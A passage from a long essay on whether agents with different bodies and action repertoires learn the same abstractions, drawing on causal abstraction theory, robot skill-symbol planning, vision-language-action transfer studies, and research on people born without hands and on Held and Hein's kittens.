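as small as possible. The term I(X; T) is the number of bits that the summary keeps about X. The term I_c(Y | do(T)) is the *causal information gain*, the average number of bits by which setting T reduces uncertainty about Y. The number γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the best summary keeps nothing, and at 1 it keeps all the control over Y that X provides. Since many detailed settings can share one value of T, "setting T" means picking among them at random, and Simoes and colleagues make every setting of X equally likely beforehand.

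One of their examples concerns a mouse gene with four positions, each of which may carry a mutation. Let Xᵢ be 1 if position i carries one, and let S be 1 for laboratory mice and 0 for mice of wild descent. Body mass, on an arbitrary scale, is

Y = S + X₁ + X₂ + (2 − X₃) · X₁ · X₂ + noise.

A mutation at position 1 or 2 alone adds one unit. Mutations at both add four, or three if there is also a mutation at position 3, which is partially protective. A mutation at position 4 has no effect. The sixteen possible combinations of mutations therefore fall into four causal groups, with effects of 0, 1, 3 and 4.

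Someone who only weighs the mice, without knowing their strain, will find that the sixteen combinations of mutations form ten groups rather than the four causal ones. Laboratory mice are heavier, and mutations at positions 3 and 4 are clues to the strain because they occur in 70 per cent of the wild-descended mice and 30 per cent of the laboratory mice. Among mice with no mutation at the first three positions, those with a mutation at position 4 have an average mass of 0.6, compared with about 0.95 for the rest. Each of the ten observational groups lies inside one of the four causal groups, as expected from the coarsening theorem.

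With γ at 1 and four values available for T, the algorithm found the right four groups in 95 per cent of runs. The older information bottleneck method, which keeps whatever helps to predict Y, failed to find them. In the mouse population of this example, recording a mouse's mutations takes about 3.7 bits on average, while recording its causal group takes about 1.4 bits and loses nothing that affects body mass.

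Simoes and colleagues prove that when γ is 1 and the number of values is right, their summary is the causal partition of Chalupka and colleagues. At lower settings, it may merge groups that have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of causal abstraction don't handle such summaries.

The algorithm worked out what altering each gene would do, without altering any, by comparing mice within the same strain and then averaging over the strains. This again favours the observer-independent account, because a learner that couldn't edit genes found the groups that a gene editor needs. But the researchers had to supply the causal knowledge that strain was the variable to adjust for.

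γ sets how much control is worth keeping, not what an agent can do. An agent's limits would instead restrict which settings of X it can bring about, but Simoes and colleagues treat all settings as equally available. For example, a laboratory might start with unmutated mice and have a tool that can alter position 1 or position 2, but never both in one mouse. The tool can also alter positions 3 and 4. Every mouse the laboratory makes has an effect of 0 or 1, and position 3 never makes a difference. This laboratory needs only one yes-or-no variable to control body mass as fully as its tool allows, while a laboratory with an unrestricted tool needs all four groups.

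### Hidden causes that always change together

In the examples so far, the learner could see the detailed variables and only had to group them. A robot with a camera, however, sees only pixels and has to infer the hidden causes behind them, such as the positions of objects. A hidden cause is *identifiable* if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the choice of labels and units.

Suppose a robot can pick up a puck and drop it anywhere on a round table, which a camera photographs from above. Two numbers specify the puck's position, but the pictures don't determine which two. They could be distances east and north, or distances along the two diagonals. Now suppose the robot can only push the puck east–west or north–south. Each push changes only one of the compass coordinates, so a learner that looks for variables that change one at a time will find those two. If the robot can only push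 along the diagonals, the same learner will find the diagonal coordinates instead.

Each robot can calculate the other's pair of coordinates from its own pair, so the two pairs carry the same information, but it can't calculate any single coordinate from just one other. This matters for the claim that agents track nearly discrete items, such as a gear's speed or temperature, rather than weighted sums of them, because each diagonal coordinate is a weighted sum of the compass coordinates and vice versa. A defender of the claim can reply that a bare table has no preferred directions, whereas a gear's speed and temperature obey separate physical laws that any agent could discover. That seems right for gears, but it doesn't settle how many of the things agents deal with are more like the table.

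Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, study this problem in general. Their learner gets pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention, without being told what the intervention changed. Earlier work showed that such pairs are enough to identify the hidden causal model if each hidden cause is sometimes the only one changed. Li and colleagues consider that requirement highly restrictive, so they allow interventions that change any group of hidden causes at once. Their framework calculates how much of the model a learner can recover from a given family of interventions. The learner may recover only a coarser version of the model.

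Two agents that can intervene in different ways may learn different variables, as an example with three hidden causes shows. Alice can change causes 1 and 2 together, or cause 3 alone. Bob can change cause 1 alone, or causes 2 and 3 together. Without further assumptions, Alice can at best separate cause 3 from a group containing 1 and 2, and Bob can at best separate cause 1 from a group containing 2 and 3. If their cameras show enough to determine all three causes, neither agent has lost any information, but they have grouped it differently, and neither grouping refines the other.

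Research of this kind assumes that there are three causes to find. If so, Alice and Bob each have an imprecise version of the same correct list, and they could recover the whole list by pooling their data.

### How many actions does it take?

An earlier experiment suggests that a fairly small repertoire can be enough. In *BISCUIT*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on videos of an agent acting in various scenes. One scene is a kitchen, with hidden variables such as the position of a plate and whether the microwave is open. The network receives information about each action but not about which variables it affects. The method assumes that every hidden variable behaves in one way while the agent is interacting with it and in another way the rest of the time. The network learns to store each variable separately and to predict, from the action and the previous frame,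 which ones the agent is touching. Lippe and colleagues report that it identified the variables accurately in three datasets modelled on robotics.

The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives the condition for this to work. No two variables can respond to exactly the same actions, and there must be at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions for n variables, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A kitchen with 20 variables needs at least 6 actions, and one with 1,000 needs at least 11. The number grows slowly because each action either affects a variable or doesn't, so k actions can produce up to 2ᵏ different patterns of effects.

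Of the results here, this one most supports the view that agents with different bodies will converge. Two robots with different sets of a dozen actions could both learn the same thousand variables, provided that, within each set, a different combination of actions affects each variable. Whether a robot can separate two variables therefore depends on which actions it has. If two burners on a stove share one knob, every action affects both or neither, and adding actions elsewhere in the kitchen won't separate them. A robot that could unplug one burner would find two variables where the other robots find one.

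Strong assumptions about the world can also stand in for actions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) shows that a high-level causal model can in principle be learned directly from low-level measurements when the data come from a "low-rank" causal graph, roughly one in which many variables affect many others through only a few channels. These channels serve as the macro-variables. Some such assumption is unavoidable because observational data don't in general determine what would happen if somebody acted, as Xia and Bareinboim (2024) explain in *Neural Causal Abstractions*.

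Other recent work includes the list of interventions in its definitions from the start. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) considers only those that are "scientifically meaningful or practically feasible". The meaningful interventions might be the same for every agent that studies a system, but the feasible ones depend on the agent's tools. A learner that must answer questions about every meaningful intervention would form the observer-independent summary, while one that needs only the feasible ones could use a less detailed summary.

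### Relating one agent's causal model to another's

Agents whose causal models differ may still be able to use each other's results. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, treat every causal model as an imperfect description from the point of view of some subject, such as a person, an AI agent or a pollution sensor. Two subjects can communicate if their models have a common abstraction that meets the consistency condition. One subject's knowledge reaches the other through this abstraction and loses whatever the abstraction leaves out. If the knowledge passes through several subjects, each of them filters it further.

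D'Acunto and Battiloro say that it makes no sense to ask for the one true causal description of a system. They say this isn't relativism, because they don't deny that causal claims are meaningful and only question whether a single description can include them all. But they start from this view as a premise. Their mathematics describes how differing models would fit together, and it doesn't show that capable agents' models have to differ.

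The framework looks for what agents share in a coarser model, whereas a defender of natural abstractions can look for it in a finer one. In the two-bit box, the only thing that can be worked out from either bit alone is a constant, so a shared abstraction that has to be correct about each individual box would let Alice and Bob tell each other nothing. The finer model is their common refinement, the pair (a, b), which contains everything that either of them knows.

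### What an agent can learn and what it has a use for

A limited set of interventions may prevent an agent from learning a distinction, or it may make the distinction not worth representing. These two effects are easy to confuse when interpreting these results.

In the puck example, the robot that pushes diagonally has never seen a picture that would single out the compass directions, but it could learn them from the other robot's recordings. Such a difference is only weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because capable agents can share data.

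The laboratory whose tool can't alter positions 1 and 2 in the same mouse could still learn that position 3 gives some protection. In the example population, 9 per cent of mice already carry both mutations, and half of those also carry the one at position 3, so the laboratory could weigh these mice and take their strain into account. But it wouldn't need to record position 3 to control the mass of any mouse it makes, and more data wouldn't change that.

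Even so, the better-equipped laboratory can work out the other's variable from its own for every mouse that both can make, which fits the idea of a shared list. The conflict is sharper if one laboratory can alter only position 1 and another only position 2. Each needs to keep only one bit to control everything it can affect, and neither bit determines the other, even if the laboratories have shared every measurement.

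But that outcome also requires that memory be scarce enough for the laboratories to drop what they don't need, and that they have no other reason to keep it. If both also had to forecast the mass of mice that somebody else had bred, they would both need the ten observational groups and would keep the same summary regardless of their tools.

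## Robots with different skills and bodies

A robot often doesn't need to learn everything it could. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) shows exactly what a robot must be able to represent if it only needs to plan with the skills it already has.

### What a planner has to represent

A *skill* here is a control program that a robot runs from start to finish, such as "drive to the cupboard". It has a set of states in which it can start, instructions for moving the motors, and a rule for when to stop. A planner needs only a description of when each skill can start and what state it leaves the world in, so it can ignore the motor instructions.

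Suppose a robot is considering a plan with two skills and knows only that the world is in one of the states in a set Z. It can be sure that it can start the first skill only if every state in Z is in that skill's start set, I₁. Let Z₁ be the set of states the world could be in after the first skill runs. The robot can be sure that it can then start the second skill only if every state in Z₁ is in the second skill's start set, I₂. The same check applies to each further skill in a longer plan.

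A robot can therefore check any plan if it can name each skill's start set and work out which states it could be in after using a skill. It needs both abilities, because a plan is certain to work if and only if every step passes this check, so any other correct method must capture the same conditions. In this theory, a *symbol* is a name for a set of states together with a test for whether the current state belongs to that set, and the robot's skills determine which symbols it needs.

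Some skills end in the same way wherever they begin, as when a robot drives to its charging dock. If all of a robot's skills are like this, it needs at most two symbols per skill, one for the start set and one for the end set. Most skills that handle objects change a few things and leave the rest alone, so the robot also has to keep track of what a skill didn't change. Konidaris and colleagues treat a goal as one more skill, which can start only once the robot has reached the goal. A different goal can therefore require a different symbol, so two robots must have the same goals for a comparison of their skills to be fair.

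### Two robots and a door

Two hypothetical robots with identical cameras are in a room with one door. The door can be open, loose (closed but not latched), latched or bolted. Both robots can drive to the door and push it. Only the second can turn the handle, which frees a latched door but not a bolted one.

| Skill | When it can start | How it leaves the world |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the door | Anywhere in the room | Robot at the door |
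| Push | Robot at the door, door loose | Door open |
| Turn the handle | Robot at the door, door latched | Door loose |

The first robot needs three symbols: "at the door", "door loose" and "door open". The second needs these and a fourth, "door latched". If the second robot knows that the door is latched, it can drive there, turn the handle and push. If it knows only that the door is latched or bolted, the plan might fail, because the bolted state is outside the start set for turning the handle. The first robot can treat latched and bolted doors as the same, since it can't open either.

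This fits the refinement rule for nested repertoires, but a new skill doesn't always add a symbol. If one of the robots learned to kick a loose door open, kicking would have the same start and end conditions as pushing. Konidaris (2015) writes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that adding new high-level skills must result in a new representation, which is true if the representation includes a rule for each skill, but the list of symbols can stay the same.

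A robot's planning vocabulary can also be coarser than its action-relative partition. Both robots can see the bolt, so latched and bolted doors lead to different observations for both, and both robots' action-relative partitions separate them. But the first robot doesn't need this distinction to plan.

Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move around a room using either of two sets of skills. With the first set, it drives to the middle of a chosen wall and needs symbols such as "at the left wall". With the second, it follows a wall until it reaches a corner or a door, and needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". Most of the places named in one vocabulary have no name in the other.

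This is weaker support for the action-relative account than it first seems. The robot has the same wheels in both cases, so it could make the same movements and reach the same places, and only its programs differ. A defender of observer-independent abstractions could add that both vocabularies follow from the robot's position on a floor plan. The two door robots are a better example because one of them physically can't turn a handle.

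### Vocabularies built from skills

Konidaris and colleagues tried their method in two simulated worlds and on a real robot.

| Setting | Numbers describing the state | Skills | Symbols | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom (simulated) | 33 | 20 | 20 | 2–3 milliseconds |
| Treasure Game (simulated) | 9 | 9 | 30 | 35–181 milliseconds |
| Two-armed mobile robot | 30 | 10 | About a dozen | 4–5 milliseconds |

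In the playroom, an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker among buttons, a ball and other objects. The researchers first worked out the start and end sets by hand, and a short program turned those sets into symbols. When a learning algorithm estimated the sets from data, small errors could make good plans look impossible. For example, the hand must be close enough to a button to press it. If the estimate of where the hand stops is slightly too wide, some of the estimated positions fall outside the start set for pressing, and the plan fails the check. So the researchers developed a second version in which symbols stand for probability distributions, and the planner calculates how likely each plan is to succeed.

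In the Treasure Game, an agent controls a character that has to find a key, open a lock, collect treasure and return home. After 4,000 practice runs of its skills, the agent could plan the whole quest, which takes at least 42 skill executions and about 3,800 basic moves. It also sorted the nine numbers that describe the game into seven groups, putting two numbers together if exactly the same skills change them. The key's horizontal and vertical positions went into one group. The character's two coordinates stayed separate because walking changes one and climbing a ladder changes the other. An agent's skills can thus determine which quantities it treats as separate variables.

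The real robot, called Anathema Device, had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. From 167 runs of its skills, it learned symbols that the researchers could interpret as "at the cupboard", "cooler open" and "not carrying anything". Some of the rules it learned reflect its body. Opening either container takes both arms, so the robot can't do it while holding the bottle and plans to open both before picking the bottle up. A person would surely have the concept "bottle in the cupboard", but the robot learned no symbol for it. The planner doesn't need one, because a bottle that is in neither the cooler nor the gripper must be in the cupboard.

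None of these experiments gave one robot two sets of skills and compared the vocabularies it learned. The claim that skills determine the symbols therefore rests mainly on the proof, which concerns the smallest vocabulary sufficient for planning. A robot that also learns by watching, or that expects to get new tools, could reasonably learn a larger one.

### New tasks and new skills

The symbols in this framework are tied to the task in which the agent learned them, which *Learning Portable Representations* describes as a major shortcoming. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that would have to practise picking up every object in every location. It would be much better for the robot to learn once, for every room, that it can pick up an object that is visible, within reach and surrounded by enough free space.

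But the symbol "within reach" covers more objects for a robot with a longer arm. Two robots could both have this symbol and plan with it in the same way, yet apply it to different objects. So a symbol that carries over from one task to another may still have to change for a robot with a different body.

A robot can also have symbols before it learns skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) describes a robot that receives symbols, such as one for holding a stick, and learns skills that make them true. In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the system first learns its symbols from demonstrations and then uses them to learn skills.

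This supports the observer-independent account, because robots with different bodies could start from the same vocabulary and each learn its own way of using it. A robot that opens doors with a gripper and one that uses a hook could both use the symbol "door open". However, the demonstrations have to come from a particular body, and learning can't make "door latched" useful to a robot that can't affect a latch.

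### Treating people as another kind of robot

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model* instead of separate skills and symbols. This neural network takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Engineers can train one such network on data from many robots and then check whether it represents different bodies in similar ways.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, extended this approach to people. Working at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, they recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing a head camera and, in most of the tests, smaller wrist cameras. They trained the company's π0.5 model on equal parts of this human data and data from robots doing similar tasks. The human data always included something the robot data lacked, such as an unfamiliar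 kitchen or a new way of sorting eggs.

| Task | What only the human data showed | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53 | 63 |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is the most informative. The robot data showed robots placing eggs in cartons, but never sorting them. A model trained on that data alone put the eggs in either carton at random. A model also trained on the human recordings sorted the eggs by colour and placed an average of four more correctly. It had therefore learned from human movements that an egg's colour should determine which carton the robot puts it in.

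The researchers also varied the robot data that the model had seen before this final stage of training. They used none, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the available variety of scenes and tasks from the kinds of robot they were testing, and then added data from many other kinds of robot. The human recordings didn't help with none or 25 per cent, but they helped a lot with 75 or 100 per cent, and adding other robots increased the benefit further. More varied robot data didn't teach the robots to sort eggs by itself, but it allowed them to learn the task from the human recordings.

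Human recordings also helped in much the same way as recordings from another robot. For clearing the table, human data and data from a different robot arm both improved the result, but neither was as good as data from the target robot. For the eggs and the dresser, human data was nearly as good as data from the target robot.

### What overlapping representations mean

Kareer and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of human and robot examples. For each example, they averaged the output of the last layer in the model's vision-language part, then plotted the results with t-SNE, which places similar representations close together on a two-dimensional plot. With little earlier training, the human and robot examples formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more as the training data became more varied.

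The researchers conclude that diverse training produces representations that don't depend on the body. The picture alone is fairly weak evidence for this. If the network stored an egg's position and colour in the same way for people and robots, but added a large number whenever a human hand was in view, the clouds would be far apart despite this shared representation of the egg. Overlapping clouds also don't show that matching moments lie together. The point for a person reaching for an egg might be next to the point for a robot closing a drawer.

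The improved scores are better evidence, because a robot couldn't learn to sort eggs by colour from human examples unless the network connected at least some of what it learned about human and robot bodies. The model could also do this after training on many scenes and tasks with only the target kinds of robot, so it didn't need a great variety of bodies first. We would expect this under the natural abstraction hypothesis if broad experience reveals features of the world that matter whatever body an agent has.

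Another plausible explanation is that a network trained on only a few scenes can learn separate responses to people and robots, but with thousands of combinations of scene and task, reusing one description of an egg or a drawer for both is more efficient. This pressure to reuse comes partly from training one network on all the data, and two agents with separate networks don't have it.

If one network controlled both door robots, it would need to distinguish latched doors from bolted ones for the robot that can turn handles. It might well keep the distinction when it controlled the other robot, because dropping it would take extra work. An engineer would then find the same representation of the door for both bodies. But this wouldn't show that a separate network for the robot that can't turn handles would have learned the distinction.

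The task design also removed most of the difference between what people and robots could do, since both can pick up an egg or put away a spice bottle. The researchers described each human hand by one position and orientation, calculated from points on the palm and two fingers, to match the format for a robot's gripper. They left out how far the hand was open, which was hard to measure, so the model had to learn from the robot data when to open or close the gripper. The study therefore provides little evidence about abstractions that people need because they have ten fingers.

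### Putting many bodies into one format

Other systems go further in giving different bodies a common description. *PrimeSim* (2026) presents a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after an action. It converts every robot's action into a list of 31 numbers, including hand positions, whether each hand is gripping, head and waist angles, and wheel speed. If a robot lacks a part, the corresponding numbers are zero.

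The shared format is a sensible way to share data, and it would hardly work if different robots had nothing in common. But the designers chose the common variables before training, so we can't count the format as something the robots discovered independently. The list has unused places for a second arm when a robot has only one, and its single yes-or-no value for gripping can't describe how a hand rolls a pencil between its fingers.

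*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that the body still matters. It compares two measures of how similar recorded episodes are, one based on a model's representation of the images and instructions and the other on the path of the robot's hand. Across three families of models, those whose two measures agreed more closely tended to produce more successful robots. This relation weakened when the movements came from a mismatched body.

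The first result fits the idea that better models capture structure that the senses and movements share. The weaker relation for a mismatched body suggests that part of this structure is specific to a particular body. But the study tests whether a representation suits a robot's movements, and a representation could suit two bodies equally well. It doesn't show whether each robot would learn a different representation by itself.

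### Agents that learn separately

A better test of convergence uses agents that don't share a network. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) compares a model trained to recognise actions with one trained to perform them. After fitting a linear map to each model's representations, the researchers could tell with over 60 per cent accuracy whether two representations referred to the same action. So an agent that only watches and one that acts can represent actions in partly similar ways. But the similarity is modest if guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and the researchers fitted the maps specifically to find it.

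*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that some networks trained to predict how a scene will change came to arrange similar situations in similar ways, even though they started from different image-processing networks. Researchers could also exchange certain parts between the better networks. All the networks learned to make the same kind of prediction in five simulated control tasks. The experiment varied how the networks processed images, so it has little bearing on agents that can perform different actions.

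Two related experiments by one team do vary the actions. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained agents to drive a simulated car seen from above. The standard car has five actions: steer left, steer right, accelerate, brake and do nothing. Some agents learned with the commands in a different order, and others learned without the option of doing nothing. The researchers divided each agent into an *encoder*, which processes the image, and a *controller*, which chooses the action.

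*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) builds on the finding that even agents trained in the same way stored images in different codes when they began from different random starting points. To translate between two agents' codes, the researchers gave both encoders matching images and fitted an affine map, which multiplies one encoder's output by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. They could then connect one agent's encoder to the other's controller without further training.

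| Where the controller came from | Score without translation | Score with translation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with the standard actions | 175 | 822 |
| An agent with reordered actions | 106 | 846 |
| An agent that could not do nothing | 213 | 781 |

All three rows use encoders from agents trained on tracks with green grass. With translation, the three scores differ by about as much as scores vary between training runs, so the change in actions made little or no difference. The same method worked much worse in a second game, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The researchers suggest that small translation errors are enough to cause a crash.

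This is evidence of translation between separately trained agents, but the differences between their actions are tiny. Changing the order of the commands leaves an agent able to do exactly the same things, and an agent with no "do nothing" command can get much the same effect by alternating between steering left and right. The agents' action-relative partitions should therefore be almost identical, so both accounts predict that translation will succeed. The encoders are also only the early, image-processing part of each network, which probably retains plenty of detail that the controller later ignores.

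A fair test would also have to keep the learning method fixed. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares agents that learn how valuable their options are with agents that directly adjust which action they choose. In the same maze, the two kinds of agent came to treat different pairs of positions as similar. Positions can be grouped by the symmetry of the problem or by their best action, and these groupings differ. Of the symmetric pairs, 38 per cent have different best actions, as mirror-image positions might when one requires a left turn and the other a right turn, and 95 per cent of the pairs with the same best action are not symmetric.

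Different parts of a single agent can form different abstractions. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate networks for choosing actions and for judging how well things were going. The first network tended to keep information relevant to choosing actions, while the second kept more about value and about how the environment changes. Comparing only the first networks of two agents might therefore show a difference that isn't present in the second networks.

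Both door robots could likewise keep "door latched" in the part that predicts what people will do next, though only the robot that can turn handles uses it to choose an action. None of these studies compares separately trained agents that differ only in the actions they can take, and by as much as these two robots do.

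## People born without hands, and kittens that could not steer

Each human brain learns separately, and a few people born without typical hands or arms have grown up in ordinary homes. They see the same doors, tools and gestures as their families but act with different bodies. If people's categories depend on the movements they can make, these people should have trouble with categories that involve hands.

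Many neuroscientists expected such trouble because of *motor simulation* theories. When someone watches a hand grasp a cup, the parts of the brain that would control the same grasp become active. According to these theories, people understand each other's actions through this silent imitation, which a person who has never had hands can't perform.

### Recognising movements one has never made

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested the prediction in eight experiments. "Despite some variability", people born with absent or severely shortened arms could perceive, predict, understand and remember arm and hand actions as well as other people could. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless that would put the arm in an awkward posture. The participants with absent or shortened arms showed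 the same bias with the same exception, so they had somehow picked up the limits of joints they didn't have.

*Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* similarly reports that DC, a man born without upper limbs, could tell whether a drawing showed a left or a right hand as quickly and accurately as other people. Like them, he took longer when the hand was in a position that would be uncomfortable to adopt.

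Two of the eight experiments produced a disagreement that took years to resolve. In one, an actress mimed twenty actions, such as playing a guitar. Viewers guessed each action from the first third of a second, then from clips that each ran slightly longer. In the other, viewers saw only twelve moving dots, which marked an actor's head and main joints. Twenty clips showed arm actions, and twenty showed actions that viewers can recognise without seeing the arms, such as walking backwards.

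All five participants did well with the mimes, but three recognised fewer arm actions from the dots than expected from the comparison group's results. Vannuscorps and Caramazza emphasised the other two, whose success seemed to show that vision alone was enough. They later reanalysed the data, tested three more people, and partly withdrew that conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023).

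| Test | Born without typical upper limbs | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Clips needed to recognise a mime (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions mimed in full view, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The comparison group had 27 people. The medians for the dots leave out the eighth participant, who was also missing her lower limbs.

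The last row matters most for abstractions. The participants recognised actions such as "playing the violin" in full view, so they had the categories, but they were worse at identifying the actions from poor evidence. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people normally match what they see directly to a stored description of the action. When the view is too poor for this, someone with hands can silently copy the movement, which keeps it in memory for longer and may remind them of an action they have performed. This fits the finding that people born without upper limbs are worse at remembering hand postures for even a few seconds.

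The eighth participant, who has two rigid fingers on a short segment below her shoulder, recognised all twenty arm actions in full view. But with the dots, she did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action, as we would expect if silent imitation helps with difficult images.

Eight people can provide only limited evidence, particularly when their bodies differ so much. Three of the others had hands of some kind, and one of these had fully working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders. Earlier studies that reported normal speed and accuracy in single individuals also relied on a statistical test that misses even a large deficit about 40 per cent of the time. The research could easily have missed a modest disadvantage in ordinary recognition.

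### Hands and tools in the visual cortex

In most people, one area of the visual cortex responds strongly to pictures of both hands and tools. This overlap also appeared in four of five people born without hands, according to the Harvard Gazette (2017). Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017), in *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, scanned the five while they looked at pictures of hands, feet, tools and other objects. The study tested whether the brain groups hands with tools because people use them together, a reasonable guess since the two don't look much alike.

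If the overlap came from a person's own experience of holding tools, people born without hands should not have had it, but they did. This favours convergence, because two groups with very different experience of acting ended up with a similar organisation. It also fits the idea that the grouping comes from the world, since anyone who watches other people work sees hands and tools move together.

But knowing where the brain processes two categories doesn't tell us which situations it treats as the same, because two people could use the same area and still draw different distinctions. Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring an abstraction in *Large-Scale Organization of the Hand Action Observation Network*. They showed videos of a hand or a foot opening or closing a door or a bin to the same five people, in the same scanning session, and to seven people with hands.

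The researchers trained a program to tell opening from closing by the brain activity of people watching videos of one object, either a door or a bin, and tested it on videos of the other. A door swings sideways and a bin lid goes up and down, so the program could succeed only if the brain activity contained something common to both kinds of opening. For hand actions, it did better than chance in three of the six brain regions they examined, both in people without hands and in people with hands. Two of the three regions were the same in both groups, and direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences.

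The program also worked when the researchers trained it on hand actions and tested it on foot actions. Both groups therefore seem to form an abstraction that includes what happens to the object but not which limb did it. This is the best evidence in these studies that people with different bodies can form the same abstraction. However, the two scanning studies used the same five participants, so the second doesn't confirm the first in a new sample.

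### What personal experience changes

The 2019 study did find one small patch of the visual cortex where hand actions were harder to tell apart in people without hands. The researchers used a lenient threshold to find it, so it may be a chance result. They still accept that experience can affect the finer details of these areas.

Other studies have found clearer differences. *Maturation and experience in action representation* (2015) tested how people born with one hand choose a grip for an object. They were slower and less accurate than other people at judging in advance which grip they would use, even for the hand they had. They still preferred comfortable grips, like everyone else. In *Both novelty and expertise increase action observation network activity*, a participant called CJ, who has residual limbs, watched actions performed with residual limbs and with hands. CJ's brain areas involved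 in observing action responded more strongly to the actions performed with residual limbs.

In *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues studied people who had lost a hand or been born without one. Those who used an artificial hand more in daily life had stronger responses to pictures of artificial hands in visual areas that normally respond more to real ones. This is some of the best evidence here for the action-relative account, because the objects that people act with seem to become part of the category "hand". But people who use an artificial hand more also see it more, and the study can't easily separate the effect of using it from the effect of seeing it.

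### Inheritance, upbringing and skilled feet

Shared genes can make brains similar even if they didn't learn about the same world. People born without hands inherit nearly all the same genes for building a brain as everyone else, and the Harvard Gazette quotes Vannuscorps as suggesting that the overlap between hands and tools may be innate. Peelen, Bracci and colleagues found in *Tool Selectivity in Left Occipitotemporal Cortex Develops without Vision* that people born blind also have an area that responds selectively to tools, in their case when they hear the tools' names. Since such an area develops without sight and without hands, it may well need little experience of any kind.

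By contrast, the brain area that specialises in letters develops only in people who learn to read. Vannuscorps and colleagues therefore suggest that genes largely determine how the brain is organised to process things that mattered throughout human evolution, such as bodies and tools, while experience matters more for recent inventions.

If they are right, the scans are weaker evidence for observer-independent abstractions than they first appear. Our ancestors had hands for millions of years, so natural selection may have built a brain suited to what those ancestors could do, and people born without hands would inherit it too. The shared organisation would then still depend on which actions were possible, but for our ancestors rather than for the person in the scanner.

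Upbringing offers another explanation. The participants grew up among people with hands, heard them talk about grasping and hammering, and watched them do it thousands of times. In terms of the two-bit box, they are like Alice when Bob tells her what his button does. Striem-Amit proposed a useful comparison in Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017), which is to study the spouses and relatives of people born without hands. They have often seen someone use tools with their feet but have never done it themselves. (Language models, which learn from what people write, raise the same question about second-hand knowledge in a purer form.)

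The most serious problem for our purposes is that feet can do much of what hands do. *Organized Toe Maps in Extreme Foot Users* describes two professional artists, born without arms, who use their feet to paint, type, eat and get dressed. Each uses one foot to handle objects and the other to hold things steady. Their brains have orderly maps of the toes, like other people's maps of the fingers.

Activity in brain areas that plan actions also seems to depend more on the task than on the limb that performs it. Neuroscience News' *Study of Reaching and Grasping With Hand or Foot* (2020) reports a Georgetown University finding that people born without upper limbs use the same brain area to reach with a foot as other people use to reach with a hand. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* describes a later study by the same laboratory, which found that areas normally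 involved in using tools by hand were active when people born without upper limbs used tools with their feet.

An action-relative partition does not depend on which muscles a person uses. All five people in the 2019 study used their feet for everyday jobs such as opening and closing doors, so they could do practically the same things to a door as everyone else. The action-relative account therefore predicts that they distinguish opening from closing just as other people do.

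People with facial paralysis partly answer this objection, since no other part of the body can smile in place of the face. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with the condition recognise facial expressions as well as people without it. But they can still show pleasure or anger with their voice and posture, and so cause many of the same reactions in others. Anyone who can talk can also ask another person to turn a handle or open a jar.

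The studies therefore test motor simulation theories much better than they test the action-relative account. They show that a person can learn a category of action without ever having made the movement. But every participant could bring about the result in some way, so the studies can't tell us what happens to someone who has no way to do it.

### One kitten walks and the other rides

Researchers have much more control over what an animal inherits and sees while growing up than they do with a person. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein gave pairs of kittens nearly the same view of the world but let only one kitten in each pair decide where to go. *Rediscovering Richard Held* calls the experiment iconic among researchers who believe that perception depends on action.

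Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in darkness until they were big enough for the experiment. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit cylinder with striped walls, attached to opposite ends of a pivoting bar. The active kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The passive kitten rode in a small basket that kept its legs off the floor. Chains and pulleys connected the two, so that when the active kitten went left or turned round, the passive one did too. Their views were closely matched, but not identical, because each kitten could move its own head.

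This arrangement is called *yoked input*, because one animal's actions determine what both of them see. Without it, an animal that moved more would also see more, so nobody could tell whether moving or seeing had caused any difference between the animals.

The researchers then tested behaviour that requires an animal to use its eyes to guide its body:

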